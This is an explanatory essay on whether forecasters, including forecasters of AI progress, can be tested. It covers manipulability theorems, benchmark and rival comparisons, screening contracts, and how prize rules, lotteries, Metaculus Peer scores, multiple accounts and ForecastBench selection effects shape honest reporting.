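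A long record is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster knows something. More data would expose someone who guesses carelessly or keeps using a bad model. But a forecaster who expects to be judged after a certain number of questions can prepare for that number, whether it is 100 or 10,000. A longer record even makes calibration easier to fake, as the random algorithm showed.

The forecaster must choose the number of periods, m, in advance, and a strategy that is safe for 100 periods may fail soon afterwards. For some tests, no single strategy is safe for every m. A tester with unlimited patience may outlast the forecaster's strategy on those tests, but she can never be sure that she has.

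### Tests without a deadline

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, found the first test that passes informed forecasters and that no random strategy can be sure of passing. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. The proof also leaves the test unusable. For example, if a forecaster predicted fair coin flips and the outcomes followed a simple repeating pattern, nobody could work out whether the forecaster had failed. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, removed the assumption and gave explicit formulas for a test.

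In a simplified version of their test, the question each month is whether a new model will top a certain leaderboard. For each number of months t, the tester uses the forecaster's theory to calculate the probability that the first t months are all No and a Yes comes later. This probability falls towards zero as t grows, and the theory's cut-off is the first t at which it is 5% or less. The tester fails the forecaster if every month up to the cut-off is a No and a Yes comes after that. Because the cut-off is set this way, an informed forecaster fails at most 5% of the time.

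A theory that gives Yes a 50% chance every month has a cut-off of five months, and one that gives it a 1% chance has a cut-off of 299. If a forecaster draws a theory at random, the cut-off is also random, but some number of months will exceed it with a probability of at least 99%. If a run of Noes lasts that long and then ends, the forecaster fails with at least that probability. This is true of every random strategy, so the test is not manipulable.

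The delay theorem still applies. To survive for m months, the forecaster can announce that the first Yes will certainly come in month m + 1, which sets the cut-off at m + 1. The tester can't fail this theory in the first m months, even if a Yes in month 1 has already proved it wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni's full test uses an infinite list of patterns instead of one. It fails an informed forecaster with probability zero, so the tester can combine it with other tests without making them less fair.

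Even the full test does not guarantee that strategic forecasters will usually fail. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that every random strategy fails on a topologically large set of histories, but such a set can have probability zero. With fair coin flips, for example, the histories in which half of the outcomes are Yes in the long run form a topologically small set that has probability one. Olszewski and Sandroni also prove that, however long a finite list of probability laws is, a forecaster who knows it can manipulate any fair test on a set of histories that has probability close to one under every law on the list.

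The test's value would be in deterring ignorant forecasters from taking it. Suppose a forecaster gets $10,000 for a theory and pays $100,000 if the tester rejects it. An informed forecaster who passes 95% of the time expects to gain $5,000. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can expect to gain about as much. If it isn't, the ignorant forecaster's worst case is a loss of about $90,000, and one who judges a gamble by its worst case will decline. But a forecaster who doubts that 10,000 months of Noes will ever precede a Yes has little reason to worry. Olszewski and Sandroni concede that less pessimistic forecasters may accept, and they don't go as far as recommending the test.

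Such tests can also discredit a forecaster but never certify one. A tester may reject a theory after finitely many outcomes, but strategic forecasters can manipulate any test that always settles a pass in finite time.

### Forecasts about events that never happened

The leaderboard test needs information that forecasters rarely give. Suppose the outcomes are five Noes and then a Yes. To work out the cut-off, the tester has to know how likely an endless run of Noes was under the theory. So she needs the probabilities that the forecaster would have given after six, seven or fifty Noes, even though the run stopped at five.

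Without such hypothetical forecasts, even unlimited data won't help the tester. In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show that strategic forecasters can pass every fair test in which the tester decides whether to reject them using only the outcomes and forecasts so far, however long the testing continues. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) extends this result to testers who wait for the whole infinite record before deciding, except for tests so irregular that proving they exist requires the axiom of choice.

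Asking forecasters to look a fixed distance ahead doesn't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem still holds if forecasters publish, in every period, a complete set of contingent forecasts for the next ten periods, or any other fixed number of periods. The tester needs both forecasts about the indefinite future and a test with no deadline. If there is a deadline, the original theorem applies even when she has the complete theory.

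AI forecasters usually supply much less than this. LEAP's panellists, for example, gave three probabilities for the Millennium problems, none of them conditional on earlier outcomes. Contingent forecasts may still be worth collecting, because a forecaster who says what they would believe in 2028 if no problem had been solved by then has less freedom to reinterpret their view later. But the theorems don't guarantee that a few such answers will expose someone who knows nothing.

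### Secret tests

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the test. Keeping the test secret may not prevent gaming, because, as Foster and Vohra point out, a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known ones. If all the possible tests are fair, so is the mixture, and the minimax argument applies to it. The forecaster only has to know the probability that the tester will choose each test.

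If the forecaster doesn't know those probabilities, the tester may benefit, because no single strategy can pass every fair test. Olszewski and Sandroni show this with two questions and tests that guarantee informed forecasters only a 37.5% chance of passing. A strategic forecaster who knows the test can get close to that chance, but a tester who anticipates the forecaster's strategy can limit it to 25% on some history of outcomes.

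The gap is much wider with ten questions. Suppose the tester secretly writes down one of the 1,024 histories and fails the forecaster only if that history occurs and the forecaster gave it less than 5%. Informed forecasters pass at least 95% of the time. An uninformed forecaster who knew which history she had written down could be sure to pass by giving it 5%, but one who doesn't know can't cover every history, because no theory can give 5% or more to more than 20 of them. However the forecaster randomises, there is some history to which they give 5% or more at most 2% of the time. If the tester wrote down that history and it occurs, the forecaster will almost certainly fail.

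To exploit this, however, the tester would have to guess which history will occur. If she writes one down at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so everybody, including people who know nothing, passes at least 99.9% of the time. If she can guess much better than that, she has knowledge of her own and could test the forecaster against it openly. Secrecy also makes the test harder to trust, because a tester who reveals her method only afterwards will find it hard to show that she didn't choose it to get the verdict she wanted.

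### From the theorems to real forecasters

The theorems describe a worst case for the tester, and most forecasters are far from it. To manipulate an arbitrary test, a forecaster has to randomise over complete theories, and a complete theory for 30 yes-or-no questions contains more than a billion probabilities. There are easy shortcuts for manipulating calibration tests and Pomatto's likelihood-ratio test, but there may be none for other tests. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) built a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving problems believed to be beyond any practical computer. In the version that Foster and Vohra describe, the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its factors, and the tester fails anyone who didn't expect the correct factors. An ignorant forecaster has to compute these factors, which anyone who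 knows the true law already knows. The result shows that manipulation can be hard, but real questions about AI don't come in this form, so it may not be hard in practice.

Evidence also suggests that many experts don't manipulate even the easy tests. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political and economic forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios, of which 15% came true, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones, of which 12% came true. Either group could have looked far better calibrated by giving a rough base rate. A failed test is therefore still informative, because people who are sincerely wrong often fail a fair test and informed forecasters rarely do.

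Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, and not only because forecasters can use elaborate strategies. The theorems give the forecaster a guarantee on every possible history, including absurd ones, but nobody needs that much to build a reputation. Quoting past base rates is usually enough to fake a calibration chart, and it will pass many other tests too. A fair test also has little power on the small sets of questions common in AI. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance that a milestone will arrive by 2030 can't fail a 95% test on that question alone.

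A forecaster can also pass a test without scoring well. Pomatto's forecaster gets the same pass as someone with deep knowledge, but beats the benchmark's total log score over ten questions by only 0.001. In the one case in 1,024 where the forecaster fails, their score is minus infinity. That makes their expected log score minus infinity, so nobody paid by that score would use the strategy.

Foster and Vohra explain that a pass mark for the score itself doesn't work for a forecaster judged alone, because the best achievable score depends on how uncertain the events really were. If every question had a true probability of 80%, an informed forecaster would average about −0.50 on the log score. If the true probabilities were 95%, the average would be about −0.20. A forecaster who scores −0.50 might therefore have known everything there was to know or missed a great deal, and the tester can't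 tell which without knowing the true probabilities. She doesn't need them to see which of two forecasters scored better on the same questions.

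## Tests against a benchmark, a rival or a contract

Comparing a forecaster with someone else doesn't solve the tester's problem by itself. The forecaster who ruled out one history at random beat a fixed benchmark 99.9% of the time without knowing anything. But that strategy works only if the tester will accept any theory at all. Pomatto shows that beating a benchmark can be good evidence of knowledge if the tester refuses theories that conflict with what she already knows about the subject.

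### Ruling theories out

The tester first announces a set of permitted theories and rejects any forecaster whose theory isn't in it. Suppose the question each quarter is whether the top score on some index of AI capability will rise by more than three points. The tester might believe that progress is steady, so that the chance of a Yes is the same every quarter whatever happened before. Each permitted theory is a single number, such as 70% per quarter. Forecasters can no longer rule out just a single history, because doing so would make some of their forecasts depend on earlier outcomes.

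Pomatto's test has four steps:

1. The tester spreads a prior probability widely over the permitted theories.
2. She averages the theories, weighted by the prior. This gives her the forecasts of an imaginary Bayesian, someone who starts from that prior and updates it as outcomes arrive.
3. The forecaster announces a theory, and the tester fixes the number of outcomes on which she will judge it.
4. The forecaster passes if the theory is permitted and gave the observed outcomes more probability than the Bayesian did.

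Whether this works depends on how far the Bayesian's forecasts are from the permitted theories. Pomatto measures the distance between two theories as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A distance close to 1 means some event is nearly certain under one theory and nearly impossible under the other. A permitted set is testable exactly when, for every small ε, there is a prior for which the Bayesian's forecasts are at a distance of at least 1 − ε from every theory in the set.

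The proof uses the fact that a theory passes when the event on which it and the Bayesian differ most occurs. If the distance between them is above 1 − ε, the theory passes with probability above 1 − ε when it is true, which protects informed forecasters. If the Bayesian's own probabilities generated the outcomes, the theory would pass with probability below ε. That holds for every theory a strategic forecaster might announce, so choosing among them at random doesn't help. Because the Bayesian's probabilities are an average over permitted theories, the strategic forecaster's chance of passing must also be below ε under at least one permitted theory.

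### A benchmark that extrapolates the trend

In the quarterly example, a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the rate reports (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r Yeses in n quarters. The forecaster in Dawid's example who tracks only the overall average uses the same rule. It starts at 50% and then follows the share of Yeses so far. The table compares this benchmark with a forecaster whose theory gives a 70% chance of Yes every quarter. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability for what happened to the benchmark's.

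| Quarter | Benchmark's chance of Yes | Forecaster's chance of Yes | Outcome | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | Yes | 0.34 |
| 2 | 67% | 70% | Yes | 0.05 |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | No | 0.18 |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | Yes | 0.15 |
| 5 | 67% | 70% | Yes | 0.05 |
| 6 | 71% | 70% | No | 0.05 |
| 7 | 63% | 70% | Yes | 0.11 |
| 8 | 67% | 70% | Yes | 0.05 |

The total is 0.98, which is also the difference between the two log scores. The forecaster gave the eight outcomes about 2.7 times as much probability as the benchmark did, and so passes the test. A third of the lead comes from the first quarter, before the benchmark had any data, because knowing a constant rate is an advantage only until the rate can be estimated from past outcomes.

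The logarithms can be added up even when outcomes depend on each other, as long as each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account. Pomatto also shows that a tester with a fixed number of questions loses nothing by asking only for the next forecast each time. The tester therefore doesn't need the hypothetical forecasts that made the tests without a deadline impractical.

Eight questions make a weak test, though. Under the uniform prior, every total from zero to eight Yeses is equally likely, so a theory passes if it gave the observed total a probability above 1/9. The 70% theory passes with four to seven Yeses, which happens 88% of the time if the theory is true. No theory passes on more than four of the nine totals, so a forecaster who knows nothing has at most a 44% chance of passing, averaged over all possible rates of Yes. With 100 questions, a forecaster who correctly says 50%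 passes 96% of the time, and one who knows nothing has at most a 21% chance. With 10,000 questions, those figures become 99.7% and 3%. At one question per quarter, it would take 25 years to reach 100.

Pomatto proves that, for any permitted set, number of questions and required pass rate for informed forecasters, some likelihood-ratio test is at least as hard to manipulate as every other test. The tester therefore can't make up for a short record by inventing another kind of test. The best likelihood-ratio test may need a different prior, and a pass mark that varies by theory. The result extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics: among tests that wrongly reject the first of two hypotheses equally often, a likelihood-ratio test wrongly accepts it least often.

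### When the trend breaks

A tester who permits the wrong theories will reject forecasters who are right. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a new training method will raise the quarterly chance of a Yes from 20% to 80% after ten quarters. Two of the first ten questions then resolve Yes, and eight of the next ten. The forecaster gave these outcomes about 175 times as much probability as the trend benchmark did, but she fails because the tester permitted only constant rates. Another forecaster, who said 50% every quarter, passes after giving the outcomes 3.7 times as much probability as the benchmark did.

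The tester could permit theories with one break, and give the Bayesian a prior over the date of the break and the rates before and after it. The forecaster in the example would still have done well, because even a Bayesian who knew the date, but had uniform priors over both rates, would have given the outcomes only an eleventh of the probability she did. But the Bayesian would have more to learn, so a reliable test would usually need more questions. A forecaster who predicts a break in the distant future may also pass the test based only on the quarters before it, in which case her prediction of the break would never be tested.

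There is also a limit to how much the tester can permit. Pomatto describes testable sets of theories that become untestable if enlarged. To construct one, the tester picks a benchmark theory and permits every theory that is far enough from it. This excludes only theories close to the benchmark, so if the benchmark is right, the tester rejects forecasters who know this.

The economist Colin Stewart takes a softer approach, which doesn't rule theories out completely. The tester compares the forecaster with her own prior beliefs and accepts that informed forecasters may fail, as long as she thinks this is unlikely. If she thinks a break in the trend has a 10% chance, she can build that into the benchmark. But she may still fail a forecaster who foresaw a kind of break she hadn't imagined.

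### Sets that stay untestable

More awkwardly, the trend test doesn't allow for uncertainty about the rate. Someone who thinks the rate is probably between 60% and 80% has to name one number. Suppose the tester instead permits any *exchangeable* theory, meaning one in which the probability of a record doesn't depend on the order of its Yeses and Noes. By a theorem of de Finetti, such a theory is equivalent to drawing a rate from some distribution and using it for every question. The imaginary Bayesian's forecasts now form a permitted theory, so any forecaster can announce them, and the tester can't fail that forecaster without breaking her promise to informed ones.

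The same problem arises for every permitted set that is convex and compact, which means roughly that it contains all averages and limits of its members. For such sets, *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) proves that strategic forecasters can manipulate any finite test that reliably passes informed forecasters. For exchangeable theories, the paper also constructs a test they can't manipulate, but it requires an infinite record. An infinite record reveals the exact rate, and the forecasts along it reveal the forecaster's whole initial distribution over rates, so the tester can check that distribution against the rate. A finite record isn't enough, even if it lets the tester estimate the rate as precisely as she likes.

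A set of permitted theories is also untestable if they are all modest variations on one baseline, so that the total evidence distinguishing them stays limited however long the record. This could easily happen in AI forecasting. If all forecasters accept the same trend and disagree only about a few questions next year, decades of further data won't separate the informed from the ignorant.

Narrowing a testable set of theories can make it untestable, because a strategic forecaster then has fewer possible truths to guard against. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, found a testable set that is convex and much larger than the set of constant rates. It contains theories whose important unknowns become clear with enough data. The forecaster names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a precise prediction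 about future frequencies, and the tester judges that prediction. An AI forecaster who is unsure of the pace of progress could accept these terms, though the date may be far off.

### Comparing two forecasters

A rival can serve as the benchmark instead. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) describe a test in which two forecasters predict the same outcomes and the tester picks the one who gave more probability to what happened. They prove that if one forecaster is informed, the test identifies that forecaster as reliably as the tester likes within a fixed time. The tester needs no prior knowledge of the subject and no permitted set. An ignorant forecaster can still do well by luck if their forecasts are close to the truth in nearly every period.

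The minimax argument behind the impossibility theorem fails when the tester can compare a forecaster with an informed rival. Suppose a coin flip sets the chance of a Yes at either 20% or 80% for all of the next ten questions. A lone forecaster who doesn't know which it is can average the probabilities that the two rates give each sequence of answers, and the tester has to treat this forecast as possibly true. But an informed rival knows the right rate and announces it. The right rate gives the actual answers more probability than the average does, unless the wrong rate fits them at least as well. That happens only about 3% of the time, so the informed rival wins about 97% of the time.

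*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses calibration instead of likelihood. Its *cross-calibration* test groups questions by the combination of forecasts they received. Suppose that on 40 questions one forecaster says between 30% and 40% while the other says between 60% and 70%. If 26 of the 40 resolve Yes, the frequency is 65%, which is within the second forecaster's range and well above the first's. The frequency can't fall in both ranges, so if two forecasters keep disagreeing by enough, at least one must eventually fail.

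An informed forecaster passes this test with probability one, whatever the others do. If an informed forecaster takes part, an ignorant one fails with probability one under all but a topologically small set of true laws. The test needs a great deal of data. With ten intervals, two forecasters can produce 100 combinations of forecasts and five can produce 100,000, so most AI surveys would leave nearly every combination empty.

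Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) replied in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* that strategic forecasters can manipulate comparative tests too. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes the result as showing that two uninformed forecasters can pass such a test independently, even if the tester has unlimited data.

These results differ because Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that at least one forecaster is informed and that the tester knows this, while Sandroni and Olszewski allow that none may be. If two uninformed forecasters enter Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, one will normally still win, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the winner is informed.

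For the case where nobody is informed, Feinberg and Stewart make the test stricter by removing the shared boundaries between intervals. Two ignorant forecasters then have no chance of both passing, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. But the stricter test can fail some informed forecasters, such as one whose true probabilities approach a boundary from below. The result also assumes that forecasters can't coordinate their random choices, because two who did could act as one and pass together.

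The assumption that somebody is informed probably holds for forecasts of next quarter's AI benchmark scores, so a long winning record on those is meaningful. But perhaps nobody has good probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and a forecaster who beats a rival on that question may only have been less wrong.

Comparison is harder still if the rivals recommend actions instead of giving probabilities. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser when an observer sees only the result of the action taken. A test that averages a score over many rounds can identify the better-informed one if the two choose simultaneously, but no such test works in general if one responds to the other's choice. Even with simultaneous choices between two actions, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed one and secure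 more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random already secures half. A funder choosing between advisers on AI is therefore better off collecting their probabilities.

### Contracts that only informed forecasters accept

The tester could also try to deter ignorant forecasters by offering a contract that pays or charges the forecaster depending on the forecast and the outcome. She hopes that only informed forecasters will sign. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, show that this fails if the true probabilities could be anything. Any contract that gives every informed forecaster a definite expected gain also lets an ignorant forecaster guarantee one.

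One of Olszewski and Sandroni's contracts pays the forecaster between $1.10 and $1.35 (taking their units as dollars) if the outcome is the one the forecaster rated more likely, and charges between $0.40 and $1.15 if it isn't. An informed forecaster who reports honestly always expects to gain at least $0.10. An ignorant forecaster who reports any single number loses money in the worst case, but can instead flip a coin to choose between reporting 0% and 100%. Either report earns $1.10 if right and costs $0.40 if wrong, so the expected gain is $0.35 whatever the outcome. Olszewski and Sandroni made the tester's job easy by assuming that informed forecasters are honest and that ignorant ones judge a contract by its worst case.

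*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) avoids this result by restricting what an informed forecaster might know. Suppose the true chance of an event is either 25% or 75%. An informed forecaster knows which, and everyone else considers the two equally likely. The tester offers $1 for naming the right outcome and charges $2 for naming the wrong one. An informed forecaster is right 75% of the time and expects to gain $0.25. An ignorant one is right half of the time, expects to lose $0.50, and declines the offer.

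The contract works because no possible truth lies between 25% and 75%. The ignorant forecaster's 50% is only an average of the possible truths, so the tester doesn't have to make the contract attractive at 50%. If 50% could be the truth, she would have to attract forecasters who knew that, and the same contract would attract ignorant ones. Babaioff and colleagues argue that she shouldn't mind losing a forecaster who knows it is 50%, whose forecast wouldn't help her decide.

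A gap like this can make a contract work on a single question, whereas a reliable pass-or-fail test needs far more data. In AI, such a gap is most likely on short-term questions with a hidden answer, such as whether a company will release a finished model this month. A well-informed person's probability would be close to 0% or 100%, while an outsider's would be somewhere between. For the date of a distant milestone, even the best-informed forecaster may have a middling probability and would then turn the contract down.

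In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) drop the assumption that experts already know the probabilities and let them learn after signing a contract. Under the contract, the expert receives a fixed fee, must name the less likely outcome, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

Suppose the chance that next year's models reach a target score is 25% or 75%, depending on which of two theories of AI progress is right. For $1,000, an expert can run a pilot experiment that points to the right theory 75% of the time. The fee is $18,000 and the penalty is $40,000. Someone who considers the theories equally likely and can't run the experiment has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. They would lose $2,000 on average, so they decline. An expert with the same beliefs can reduce the chance of the penalty to 37.5% by running the experiment, and would gain $2,000 on average after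 paying for it.

This contract turns away only charlatans who are unsure which theory is right. A charlatan confident enough in one theory to give the less likely outcome a chance below 45% will sign. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and repel every charlatan, because a charlatan can hold any belief that an expert can. The tester also has to know roughly what the experiment costs and how much it helps. If it cost more than $5,000, it would not be worth running at this penalty, and experts evenly split between the theories would decline along with the charlatans.

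Barreras and Riascos combine a contract with a rival. Each forecaster receives a small bonus plus an amount proportional to the rival's Brier score minus their own. Suppose the bonus is $50, each point of Brier score is worth $1,000, and an ignorant forecaster considers any probability from 20% to 80% possible. An informed forecaster expects to receive at least the bonus, because the Brier score is proper. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% expects to lose $40 if the true probability is 80% and the rival knows it, and no other report, even a random one, has a better worst case.

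This works as long as each ignorant forecaster fears that the other might be informed. Unlike in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, the tester doesn't need to know that one of them is. But if two ignorant forecasters agree to submit identical forecasts, their Brier scores cancel and each is sure to collect the bonus, so the tester pays $100 without learning anything.

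## Contests, prizes and leaderboards

Most organisers hold a contest instead of drawing up contracts for individual forecasters. They score everyone with a proper rule and give a prize to the forecaster with the best total. But a proper rule only guarantees that honesty gives the best expected score, and a forecaster who wants the prize cares about the chance of finishing first.

### What a first prize does to a proper rule

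Suppose 100 forecasters answer a single question, and all of them correctly believe that the chance of a Yes is 70%. The prize goes to the best Brier score, with a random draw if there is a tie. If everyone reports 70%, everyone ties, and each forecaster has a 1% chance of winning. If one forecaster reports 100% instead, they win whenever the answer is Yes, which gives them a 70% chance. The false report worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize doesn't depend on the expected score.

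A forecaster whose rivals all say 70% can win just as often by reporting 71% as by reporting 100%. Forecasters who can't predict their rivals' reports have to exaggerate more, because they need to be more extreme than all of them. If 100 forecasters play this way on an event with a 70% chance of happening, one stable outcome is that 70 of them say 100% and 30 say 0%. Each then has a 1% chance of winning, nobody gains by switching sides, and anyone who moves to a moderate forecast never wins.

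These 100 reports still average 70%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, though better ways of combining forecasts can make good use of honest reports. Gaming may therefore not matter to an organiser who only wants the crowd's average, but one who wants to find the best forecaster will end up with someone who picked the right side by luck.

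When forecasters give a single number instead of a probability, they may do best by misreporting their estimate only slightly. Suppose a benchmark score is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100, and the closest of three guesses wins. If all three forecasters say 50, each wins a third of the time. If one of them switches to 49.9, that forecaster wins almost half the time.

Forecasters do tailor their entries to win prizes. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the machine-learning platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. AI forecasters have had similar incentives. Metaculus ran a contest on AI progress with fixed prizes by rank, which in one category ranged from $7,500 for first place to $1,500 for fifth. A post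 co-written by the forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that such prizes distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions.

### A lottery with honest odds

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. If the rivals' reports are fixed, a forecaster's report on one yes-or-no question can lead to only four results: always winning, winning only on a Yes, winning only on a No, or never winning. Because there are infinitely many possible reports, many of them must lead to the same result, and the forecaster has no reason to choose the honest one among them.

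Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. In a contest with n forecasters, each one wins with probability

(1/n) × (1 + the rivals' average Brier score − the forecaster's own Brier score).

These probabilities always add up to 1. A forecaster can't change the rivals' scores, so they can raise their chance of winning only by improving their own expected Brier score, which they do by reporting what they believe. The table shows the chance of winning for one forecaster whose 99 rivals all report the true 70%.

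| Report | Prize for the best score | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.96% |
| 70% (honest) | 1% | 1.00% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.91% |

The subtraction in the formula is important because dividing by a total instead can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an organiser made each forecaster's chance proportional to 1 minus their Brier score, and divided by the total so that the chances add up to 1. The total is smaller when the unlikely outcome occurs, so each point is worth more in that case. If two forecasters both believe 70% and one reports it, the other would do best to report about 62%.

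The lottery also works for forecasters who dislike gambling, since they still prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. But it needs a score with a fixed range, because otherwise some chances could be negative. This excludes the log score, and Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest where honesty is the best strategy can consistently favour forecasters who are more accurate by that score.

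Honest reporting maximizes a forecaster's expected winnings in this lottery, but only by a small margin. With a $1,000 prize, a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 100% loses 90 cents in expected winnings, so even a mild wish for publicity could outweigh the lottery's incentive. The lottery also does little to pick out the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all completely wrong wins only 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one question and two forecasters, no contest in a broad class of those that reward honest reporting can do better.

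### More questions, and questions that move together

With many questions, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances over all of them and hold a single lottery. Honesty remains the best strategy no matter how the questions are related, but with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, however many questions there are.

Witkowski and colleagues' second mechanism holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The organiser first shrinks the scores slightly so that nobody is certain to win or lose a lottery. Better forecasters win more lotteries on average, so if the questions are independent, the chance that the most accurate forecaster gets the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

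This takes a very large number of questions, though. Suppose every question has a true probability of 70%, and one of two forecasters says 70% each time while the other says 50%. The better forecaster wins each lottery with probability 52%, and needs about 1,700 questions to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. If the organiser compared total Brier scores instead, and neither forecaster changed their forecasts, about 60 questions would be enough. According to *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023), the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, so going from 2 forecasters to 100 multiplies it by more than 300.

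Organisers need fewer questions if they accept nearly honest reports. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) calls a contest approximately truthful if a forecaster whose report is more than a set distance from their beliefs could always do better with a different report. The contests it studies draw the winner at random, and each forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with their total score.

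Holding a lottery for each question encourages honest forecasts only under belief independence, which means that each forecaster believes the outcome of one question, and the rivals' reports on it, carry no information about the outcomes and reports on the others. AI questions often fail to meet this condition. Suppose a single model release will settle 20 benchmark questions, with a 70% chance that all resolve Yes and a 30% chance that all resolve No, and the only rival says 50% to everything. A forecaster who honestly says 70% to all 20 wins the most lotteries about 58% of the time, while one who says 100% does so about 61% of the time. The honest forecaster will probably lose anyway if the questions resolve No, so they can give up their small chance of winning in that case for a better chance if the questions resolve Yes.

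Linked questions also make it harder to identify the best forecaster, whether or not forecasters are honest. Witkowski and colleagues show that no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster if all the questions always resolve the same way as each other, however many questions there are.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* proves that the approximately truthful contests remain so even if questions are correlated within blocks, provided the blocks are independent of each other. An organiser could put all the questions about one model release into a block. But if a single underlying capability drives most benchmark scores, as Epoch AI suggests it may, the blocks for different releases won't be independent. Real contests usually use a rougher fix. Metaculus, for example, gives less weight to questions that are strongly correlated with others in the same tournament.

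### Prizes in proportion to points

Organisers can also split the prize among many forecasters according to their points. Metaculus uses Peer scores, which its *Scores FAQ* defines as 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score on a question and the average log score of everyone else. If a question resolves Yes and three forecasters said 80%, 50% and 40%, their Peer scores are about +58, −12 and −46. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero.

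A forecaster's rank depends on their total Peer score over the tournament. Their share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that total, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain gives an example in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, which announced the current rule. Three forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool. The second is as skilled as the first but joined halfway through, so they get half the points and a quarter of the money.

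Metaculus considered paying in proportion to points, but found in tests on past tournaments that this spread the money too thinly. The older rule, which took the exponential of the total, sometimes gave one person over 90% of the pool. Sylvain reports in *New Tournament Scoring* that squaring the total would have given the top forecaster 21% of the money on average, compared with 41% under the old rule.

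Squaring brings back some of the incentive to gamble, because an extra point is worth more to someone who already has many. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions. The number matters because forecasters with fewer points have more reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% on the last question of a large tournament, and everyone else says 50%. If the forecaster already has 1,000 points, they maximise their expected prize by reporting about 72%. If they have only 100, the best report is 99.9%, the highest that Metaculus allows. A bad miss would take their total below zero, but they would win no less prize money than with a total of zero, so they risk little by exaggerating.

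### Extra accounts and partners

A second account makes it much easier to win a prize for first place. If 99 rivals say 70%, someone who enters 100% from one account and 0% from another is certain to win. Metaculus' rule has a similar weakness, because negative totals carry no penalty. A person with two accounts could make opposite bold forecasts, collect the winnings from one and abandon the other.

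Witkowski and colleagues' lottery removes the reason to make opposite forecasts, but forecasters can still gain by entering twice. Every entry starts with an equal chance of winning, so a second account nearly doubles its owner's chance even if it adds no information.

Organisers therefore rely on identity rules. Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters a tournament more than once and normally bans shared accounts and teams. Its contests for bots, automated forecasters built mostly on large language models, once allowed one bot per person or team. The 2026 rules allow one prize-eligible bot per user, and bot makers must let Metaculus inspect their code. Several bots from one company may still compete, though not for several prizes. Two bots from the startup Preseen finished second and fifth in the spring 2026 contest.

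Two friends who agree to split a first prize can also collude by making opposite forecasts, just as one person with two accounts would. Under the lottery, they gain by making the same forecast instead. If one believes 40% and the other 80%, they can both report 60%. The sum of their Brier scores is then 0.08 lower than if they had been honest, whether the answer is Yes or No, so their combined chance of winning goes up. If both are well informed, pooling their knowledge may improve the forecasts, but the organiser can no longer tell who knew more.

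Multiple entries cause a statistical problem on a leaderboard without prizes, even if everyone is honest. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by FRI, continually tests AI systems on new questions and compares them with superforecasters who answered an earlier set. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a superforecaster who warned that, with enough evaluations, one system will beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the argument is correct. A developer with twenty equally good versions of a system can submit them all and advertise the one that happens to score highest.

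The remedy is to select forecasters on one set of questions and compare them on another, so that luck on the first set can't help them on the second. Metaculus does this in FutureEval, its series of bot contests. In spring 2026 it picked a team of the ten best of 173 bots using questions only bots had answered, then compared the team with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions.

### Copying the crowd

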